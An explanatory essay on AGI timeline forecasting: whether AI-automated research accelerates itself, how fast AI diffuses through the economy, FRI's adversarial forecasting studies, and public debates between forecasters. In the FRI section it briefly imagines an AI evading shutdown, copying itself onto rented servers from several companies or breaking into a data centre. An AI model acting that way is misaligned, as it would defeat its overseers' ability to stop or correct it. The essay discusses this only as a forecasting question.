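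Companies might not accept that limit. Christiano thinks none of the current approaches to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Both worry that companies will let the loop run anyway and hope the AIs solve the problem along the way, so neither takes poor alignment prospects as a reason to expect slow progress. Misalignment lengthens a timeline only if someone acts on it, so forecasters put it in the condition about deliberate slowdowns.

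### Slow loops through the economy

People who doubt a software explosion may still expect AI to greatly speed up economic growth. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 episode of Patel's podcast, Erdil and fellow Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu found an intelligence explosion implausible but expected AI to eventually make the economy double every year or two.

Those views are compatible if the feedback works through money and hardware. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops could sustain an acceleration even if software research alone could not. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so an acceleration that needs them arrives much later than one that needs only software. This delay accounts for a good part of the gap between forecasts in the 2020s and those in the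 2040s.

### How strong the loop is now

Companies can find out whether the loop is strengthening before research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's effective training compute, through either better software or more chips, adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also roughly double the effective research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

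Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, though they think the staff probably overestimated the gain. The threshold is uncertain too. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, it falls to about 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough at 9%.

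A newer comparison gives a lower figure. In one of their model runs, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The best score on the index rose by about 12 points between those months. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, effort grew by about 3% per point. If the pace is proportional to the square root of effort, effort grew by about 6% per point, which is still below 15%.

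The loop could still strengthen, because AI adds more as it takes over the last tasks. While people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, output can rise at most tenfold. If AI takes over another 5% of the work, people's share falls to a twentieth and the limit doubles. Lifland and colleagues find that the gain from each point must have been increasing recently, and Cunningham and colleagues also expect it to rise.

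### Why short-range forecasts depend on this

The arrival date of the first automated researchers does not depend strongly on r. When Lifland and colleagues extend recent trends without any further speed-up from automation, they get a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, which includes the feedback, gives a median only months earlier, as early as February 2027 under some assumptions.

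What comes next depends much more on this feedback. Lifland and colleagues think Top-Expert-Dominating AI could well arrive before 2028, which leaves little time after the first automated researchers. In a simple model by Davidson, which they also use, superintelligence is about a year away if a software explosion happens. Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Patel expects automated research to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. In the first table above, that requires an r of only about 1.1, but also the fivefold jump at the start.

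Someone who thinks compute will limit research to twice its old pace can accept every measurement from 2026, agree that automated researchers will arrive in 2027, and still expect AI to take many more years to match experts at everything else. This crux matters so much in late 2026 because, once both sides expect AI to do most AI research soon, disagreement about when that will happen can no longer explain their different AGI timelines.

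### What the next year could show

How much progress companies get from each increase in AI labour is better evidence of whether r is above 1 than the overall pace of progress. A faster pace in 2027 would not settle the question, because the spread of automation should speed up progress either way.

| Measurement by late 2027 | If research feeds on itself | If bottlenecks hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the overall pace | Well above 2 and still rising | Levels off while companies run many more agents |
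| Extra research effort per index point | Rises past about 15% | Stays below 10% |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Falls faster and faster, even where chips are scarce | Falls at the old rate, or only in a few areas |
| Companies' research budgets | Move towards running AI researchers | Move towards chips for large experiments |

The first row could have a clear result soon. An elasticity of 0.5 with equal starting weights means that AI labour can at most double the pace of research, and Lifland and colleagues already estimate its effect at a factor of 1.7. A reliable estimate of 2.5 would rule out an elasticity of 0.5 but not one of 0.7, which allows a speedup of up to 5. That limit is still low enough to prevent an explosion.

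Experiments inside companies would be more informative than watching the overall pace of research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could vary the amount of AI labour in the same way, or more easily, ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If it also published how much this had sped up its research, outsiders could start to estimate the limit on that speedup.

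## How fast AI spreads through the economy

Even if automated research made AI far more capable within a year, hospitals, banks and factories would still have to adopt it. Economists call the spread of an invention into products, firms and everyday jobs "diffusion". For forecasters who define AGI by its economic effects, reaching AGI requires diffusion as well as capability.

Other milestones don't require customers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone with a system it never sold. The forecasters still treat revenue as evidence of what AI can do. In August 2026 they added revenue and coding speed-ups to METR's time horizons as ways of predicting the date,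 and all three methods gave similar answers.

Adoption can also change how soon AI reaches a given level of capability, because customers pay for the chips that train the next model, and their use of AI produces data from real jobs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects to incur half of that by the end of 2030. That half is more than five years of revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion, so the company needs sales to keep growing fast.

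### The four stages of "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades. The table follows the four stages in Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk on the essay.

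| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Can be very fast |
| Products | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable, and real-world mistakes are costly | Over two decades for self-driving cars |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habits, learning and safety rules | Decades in some high-stakes uses |
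| Adaptation | Firms, laws and norms change to suit AI | Many people have to change together | Nearly 40 years for electric factories |

Narayanan and Kapoor don't forecast how many years each stage will take. Most of the decades they expect come from the last three stages, so they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows how hard it can be to turn a method into a product. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool therefore looked accurate on old records, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

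Electrification shows why the last stage takes so long. Factory owners gained little from electric power at first. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms worked out how to do this by trial and error.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that an economic definition of AGI gets harder to meet as AI advances. Once machines do a task cheaply, the task loses value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. A forecaster waiting for AI to do all economically valuable work could wait indefinitely, even after AI has taken over all the work people did in 2025.

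The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* puts AI among the fastest-adopted technologies in history and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". They point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. Their original essay makes the same point with an August 2024 survey, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

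Working hours are the better measure for this purpose. If AI assists with 2% of them and the odds (assisted hours divided by unassisted ones) triple every year, it will assist with half of all working hours in about three and a half years. If the odds grow by 30% a year, reaching half will take about 15 years.

### Narayanan's exception

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in a reply to the essay that recursive self-improvement was a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the 2025 guide that it wasn't a crux for them, because AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

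By July 2026 that concession had become part of the main claim. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Whether automated research would speed up further research now looks closer to a shared crux than it did in 2025. But answering that question wouldn't settle how fast AI would spread through the economy, because someone could expect a software explosion and still agree with Narayanan about how long hospitals would then take to change.

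### Workers who can be copied

People who expect rapid diffusion think electricity is the wrong comparison for AI. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory around electric motors, but a firm that hires a remote worker mostly provides a login and some instructions. If AI could do everything a good remote worker does, it could take over an existing role without the firm having to reorganise much.

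Once an AI could do an accountant's job, its developer could run as many copies as its chips allowed, whereas each new human accountant takes years to train. The AI could also do much of the work of installing itself, such as reading the manuals for an old payroll system, writing software to connect to it and training staff. If established firms were slow to adopt AI, new firms could build around it from the start and take their customers.

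This argument depends on the AI being able to do a worker's whole job. If a system is excellent at half of a job and poor at the rest, someone has to divide up the work and check the results, and that reorganisation is slow. Much of the dispute about diffusion is therefore about tacit knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need practice in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation, because firms don't write down most of what their employees know. An AI that learned on the job as well as a new hire would remove much of that delay.

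Being able to copy AI wouldn't remove every delay in its adoption. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition among the remaining obstacles, and says people dismiss them too easily with a remark about "competitive pressures". AI could draft a licence application in a minute, but the regulator would still control how long a decision took. The argument that copying speeds adoption is strongest for unregulated office work and weakest for medicine, law and anything physical.

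### When nine steps out of ten become instant

Suppose a bank has ten employees who handle loan applications in sequence. Each does one step, which takes a day, so an application takes ten days and the bank finishes one a day. Then AI makes the first nine steps instant. An application now takes one day, but the bank still finishes only one a day, because the last employee, who approves the loans, needs a day for each.

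The bank can get more out of the AI by making the other nine employees approvers, which would let it finish ten applications a day. If the law requires approvers to hold a qualification that takes three years to earn, most of the gain comes three years after the AI arrives.

If AI later learns to approve loans too, and the bank and the law allow it, the limit disappears. Output might therefore hardly change while AI takes over nine steps, then jump when it takes over the tenth. Both sides should expect modest economic effects until then, so those effects are weak evidence of how soon AI will take over the last step.

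### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, since AI is more advanced there than in most other work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The estimates below are for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

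| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The data can't show whether many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

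Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes human effort a very tight bottleneck. If the two started out equally important and AI only wrote code, even unlimited code would raise output by at most 26% at the next stage and 10% at the stage after that. Much larger gains would require AI to take over the later stages as well.

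In June 2025 the technology chief of one software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the paper's more cautious estimate, developers' own use of AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

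The company had more than three times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It handled the extra work mostly by having AI review changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers later reversed changes at the same rate as before, which is reassuring, but that rate is a coarse measure of quality.

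Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can point out that the company needed ten months to reach its target under nearly ideal conditions, with enthusiastic managers and no limits on AI spending. The gain from adopting AI was also only about 12% in its older code, compared with 44% in newer projects, and most of the economy is more like the older code. Their opponents can reply that AI went from writing almost none of the company's changes to about 90% of them in those ten months, and then took over much of the step that was holding it back, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. Neither group can say how much more useful the company's software became, because pull requests don't measure that.

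### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If it tripled every year from there, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't treat this as a serious forecast, but it means that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy.

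Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue growth slowed to the equivalent of about 2.4-fold a year in the three months after July, down from more than sixfold earlier in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The two figures total about $131 billion.

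These rates are informal, since a company can multiply one good month's revenue by 12, but Anthropic's rates are consistent with its accounts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, or $68 billion a year, which is between the company's July and October rates.

You and Bye ask whether the growth comes from better models or from the spread of abilities that models already have. The first kind of growth can continue as long as models improve, while the second usually fades after a few years. OpenAI's revenue recently stood still while GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is evidence against using revenue as a measure of capability. Revenue may have stalled because customers preferred a competitor.

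The slowdown could still delay AGI by reducing what companies can spend on chips. Suppose AGI requires computing that the two companies can afford only once their revenue reaches $1 trillion a year, a figure chosen for illustration. Growing from $131 billion to that level would take under two years if revenue tripled annually, but five years if it grew by 50% a year.

### Productivity, jobs and GDP

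AI's effect on the whole economy is much harder to see. Even after that growth, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue in August was only about a thousandth of the world economy, by You and Bye's figures. GDP is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI inside it never does anyone's job.

The effect on jobs varies by occupation. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay lists copywriters and translators among the few occupations that had already lost many jobs by 2025. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But Narayanan's slides show the profession projected to grow for decades, apparently not because radiologists are known to be better than AI at anything. People who expect AI to spread quickly can answer that a system that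 only reads scans could never do a radiologist's whole job.

Quite a large effect from AI would not show up in national productivity figures. Narayanan and Kapoor translate the 2024 survey into a gain in American labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about 25% more output in the hours when people used AI. At that rate, the share of hours worked with AI would have to rise by four percentage points in a year to add one percentage point to productivity growth. AI could transform programming and barely change total productivity, because programming is a small share of all work.

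### What each side would have to see

Both sides can cite these figures as support because both expected them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted fast progress in methods and slow change in the economy. People with short timelines think AI can't yet replace most workers, so they didn't expect mass unemployment in 2026 either.

The disagreement should become testable once AI can do a job as well as the people who hold it, by an employer's own standard and at a lower price. Researchers could then measure how long firms take to give AI half of that work. If the delay in bookkeeping, insurance claims and customer support were a year or two, as it was for writing code at the company He and colleagues studied, the electricity comparison would be hard to defend. It would be even harder to defend if the same happened in hospitals and courts, or if productivity grew by 5% or more for several years running.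 Narayanan could invoke the exception for a discontinuity, but by then the two sides' forecasts would be much the same.

People who expect rapid diffusion should concede if, three years after AI meets that standard in most remote jobs, firms still employ about as many people to do them. Weak sales alone wouldn't prove them wrong, since the product may not be good enough yet. Slow adoption also wouldn't refute a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because only one company has to build it. It would mean the forecaster was wrong about how soon AI would spread to the rest of the economy.

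## Structured adversarial collaborations between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice brought together people with opposing views of AI, given them weeks or months to argue, and recorded whether their forecasts changed. Both studies were mainly about the risk of catastrophe, but they included some questions about when advanced AI would arrive. They are also good evidence of how far discussion moves forecasters.

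### The persuasion tournament of 2022

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change made and discussed forecasts on 172 questions. FRI rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share their best evidence.

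*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The paper also reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

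The groups also disagreed about nearer events. The experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

### How the forecasts held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

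| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are far from independent, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of between two and four, compared with about 65 if they were independent. This is some evidence for the experts' view, but it wouldn't settle an argument about AGI.

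The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Because the experts expected faster technical change in both fields, their more accurate AI forecasts could reflect a better understanding of AI or just a greater readiness to expect progress.

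Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. Accuracy also had no significant correlation with forecasts of long-term risk. Track records on these questions, which mixed AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, therefore gave no basis for judging either camp more credible.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the recent trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

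### Eight weeks in 2023

Some readers of the 2022 results thought the participants hadn't engaged enough to change their minds. Others complained that the experts included few people who could make a strong case for AI risk. To test these explanations, FRI designed a smaller study, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

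FRI recruited the sceptics from the XPT, choosing people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and seemed collaborative. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people likely to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

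The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts. It also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions that were developed in more depth.

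The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even that small change had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than these three had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

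Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group did. This test is fairly easy to pass, since someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations rarely report a clear change of mind either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. By a simple count, FRI's forecasters changed their minds more often, since 15 of the 22 revised their forecasts for a reason other than a typo, but that count would include a move as small as 0.1% to 0.12%.

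### The cruxes they found

FRI ranked the questions by value of information, or how much the median member of each group expected to learn from the answer. The table below instead gives that value as a share of the maximum, which would order some questions differently. The first seven rows include the leading cruxes of one group or the other, and the last three are closer to the usual arguments about timelines. Each cell lists the concerned group's median first.

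| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance of a yes (concerned / sceptics) | Share of maximum information (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / under 0.01% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a theoretical solution | 5% / 5% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
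| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 0% / 0.45% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% / 0.3% | 0.09% / 0.03% |
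| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% / 70% | 0.48% / 0% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 0.29% / 0% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 0% / 0% |

Each camp's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Most participants probably saw such a change as evidence, rather than meaning that they would simply follow their peers. If superforecasters became worried by 2030, for example, a sceptic could reasonably infer that something alarming had happened. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts at all, so learning the answer would on average leave the camps further apart.

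In both groups, the median value of every question in the table was below 3% of the maximum, although the median participant's own best crux was worth 5–10%. People in the same camp often had different cruxes.

FRI expected the question about METR to do more than any other to bring the camps together. Counting both versions of the question, it was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the median pair, FRI expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap.

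That pair were Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9% (both names are aliases). Blake would stay near 0.2% either way, while Yael would go up to 30.5% after a yes and down to 19.4% after a no. Their gap of 22.7 percentage points would therefore grow to about 30 or shrink to about 19. Blake thought a yes was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, and FRI used a compromise of 22%. That gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, or 21.5 when Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it from their logarithmic measure.

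The expected gap is still 22.7 points using Yael's probability of a yes, but 20.9 using Blake's, which is lower. All of the expected narrowing therefore comes from giving some weight to Blake's probability. This was the best crux in the study, and it would narrow the gap mostly because Yael would become less worried after a no showed that nothing had gone wrong.

### What the study found about dates

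The two groups seemed to agree about powerful AI, which FRI defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed enormously about when AI would become the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023.

| Forecast | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
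|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Powerful AI by 2100, but not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| World economy reaches at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI displaces people as the main force in the world | 2045 | 2450 |

The agreement in the first row does not show that the groups shared a timeline for powerful AI. In 2023 the deadline was 77 years away, and a 90% chance by 2100 is compatible with a median of 2040 or of 2085. FRI would have had to ask for a whole distribution to find out.

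The sceptics gave several reasons why such a system might not take over for centuries. The last few per cent of tasks might include some very important ones, as they have for self-driving cars. AI would need robots to gain power over physical resources, and robotics might progress slowly. Companies might find the system too expensive to deploy, or society might decide against using it. Two sceptics said they would change their view of AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data roughly as people do. Long-timeline forecasters raise most of the same doubts about tacit knowledge and diffusion, but these sceptics expected powerful AI within the century.

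The forecasts for rapid growth also show why cruxes about risk can't simply be reused for timelines. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15% and the highest in the sceptical group was 11.2%, so the two ranges didn't overlap. Anyone arguing about timelines would want to know which group was right. But participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of a catastrophe. Ten thought it would make one more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took rapid growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

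### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When the first of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
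| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

The concerned group and the sceptics gave similar chances of at least one bad outcome, 40% and 30%. The concerned group placed nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of theirs after 2200. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the camps disagree less over long periods.

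However, both the set of outcomes and the deadline changed, and the two changes had different effects. The concerned group's final forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including milder disasters, with the same deadline, cuts that ratio to less than five, and extending the deadline to 3023 cuts it further, to 1.3. Measured as a ratio, then, most of the convergence comes from including milder disasters. In percentage points, though, including them widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the later deadline narrows it, to 10. Timing therefore accounts for a good part of the disagreement about risk, but how much depends on the measure.

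### Which questions have answers in 2026

One question was whether an AI would solve a famous mathematical problem, with the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems listed. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 already counts as a yes, so AI progress surprised the sceptics less on this question.

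The answer should change hardly anyone's view of the risk. The concerned forecasters' median estimate was 20% if the answer was yes and 23.75% if it was no, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. The same result might matter a great deal for a forecast of AGI, as it has for Patel.

Most of the other questions ask whether something will happen by 2030, so only a yes can settle them early. Counting only the answers available in 2026 would therefore make the people who expected dramatic events look more accurate than they may turn out to be. For example, a collapse in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level now looks very unlikely, but the question stays open. The sceptics' two top-ranked cruxes depend on surveys of superforecasters in 2030, so nobody can resolve them before then.

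Even the METR question could lead to an argument over its answer, because the rules let whichever group does the testing decide what counts as evading shutdown. The group might only require an AI to rent servers from several companies and restart itself whenever one copy stopped, or it might require the AI to break into a guarded data centre, which is much harder.

### Weaknesses in the design

With 11 people in each group, a single unusual participant can change a median. FRI checked its rankings by bootstrapping, drawing thousands of simulated groups from the participants. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each competing question in roughly three-quarters of the samples, but much of the ranking below it was noise.

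FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so we can't use the size of the gap between them to estimate how much people disagree in general. They were also good at explaining themselves and willing to cooperate, which should have made persuasion easier than it is in public debate.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had the extra reading and question sessions, all of which presented the concerned side's case. The study was therefore a fairly strong test of whether that case persuades sceptical forecasters who give it time, but a weaker test of whether the sceptics' case could persuade people worried about AI.

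The conditional forecasts were unstable too. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was below their starting estimate. They also tended to say that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because of the political response to GPT-4. If people predict their own reactions this badly, the rankings of cruxes are only rough.

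Because the sceptics' probabilities were tiny, any question was also unlikely to look important to them in absolute terms. The 2030 deadline made this worse, because it left 70 years in which the catastrophe could still happen or not. FRI also asked about each crux separately, so the study has no data on combinations. Several alarming answers together might move a sceptic much further than any one of them.

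A collaboration about timelines would avoid some of these problems. On FRI's measure, someone who puts a 10% chance on AGI by a certain date has about 40 times as much to learn as someone who puts a 0.1% chance on extinction. Questions that resolve in a year or two would also cover much more of the period in dispute. The organisers would need to ask each person for a full distribution over dates, give both sides equally demanding reading, and get forecasts for combinations of cruxes, such as AI that learns on the job but spreads slowly. They could also include questions that resolve during the study, to check whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would.

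## Public debates between short-timeline and long-timeline forecasters

Forecasters also argue about AGI dates in public, usually for a few hours and without anyone recording whether their forecasts change. Erdil and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are near opposite ends of the range, have debated this way since 2023, and their main disagreement has moved from whether AI can handle unfamiliar tasks to whether automated research would keep speeding itself up.

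### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, November 2023

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, hosted a three-hour written dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil. All three had estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka gives their medians as 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both relied on a compute-based model like Cotra's 2020 spreadsheet. Erdil gave this kind of model a 50% chance of having captured most of what mattered. He more or less agreed with Cotra if it had, but otherwise he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a long wait. Cotra's median was 13 years, so Erdil's view implied at least a 25% chance of AGI within 13 years, even though his own median was 40 years.

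They also argued about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo thought it applied to plans, which people make by imagining one step after another, but not to trends. For example, people don't halve the slope of a long decline in computing costs to be safe. He would add about three years to his forecast for unexpected delays, and he thought the other two wanted to multiply the whole forecast.

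The main crux was transfer learning, or how well a system handles tasks unlike those it trained on. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah but can also run companies. Neither Erdil nor Cotra expected AI to transfer its skills nearly that well within a few years. Erdil saw this as a major reason to think AI wouldn't speed up its own development much. Cotra thought it still could, and compared such an AI to a grizzly bear, which is superb at catching salmon but can't learn much else.

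Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed on a test of whether an AI trained on some kinds of video game could transfer its skills to a completely new kind, such as a first-person shooter, and play it decently after an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would shift him substantially towards shorter timelines. Strong transfer would also have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's dates. It wasn't a crux for Kokotajlo, who expected AI to automate research without it.

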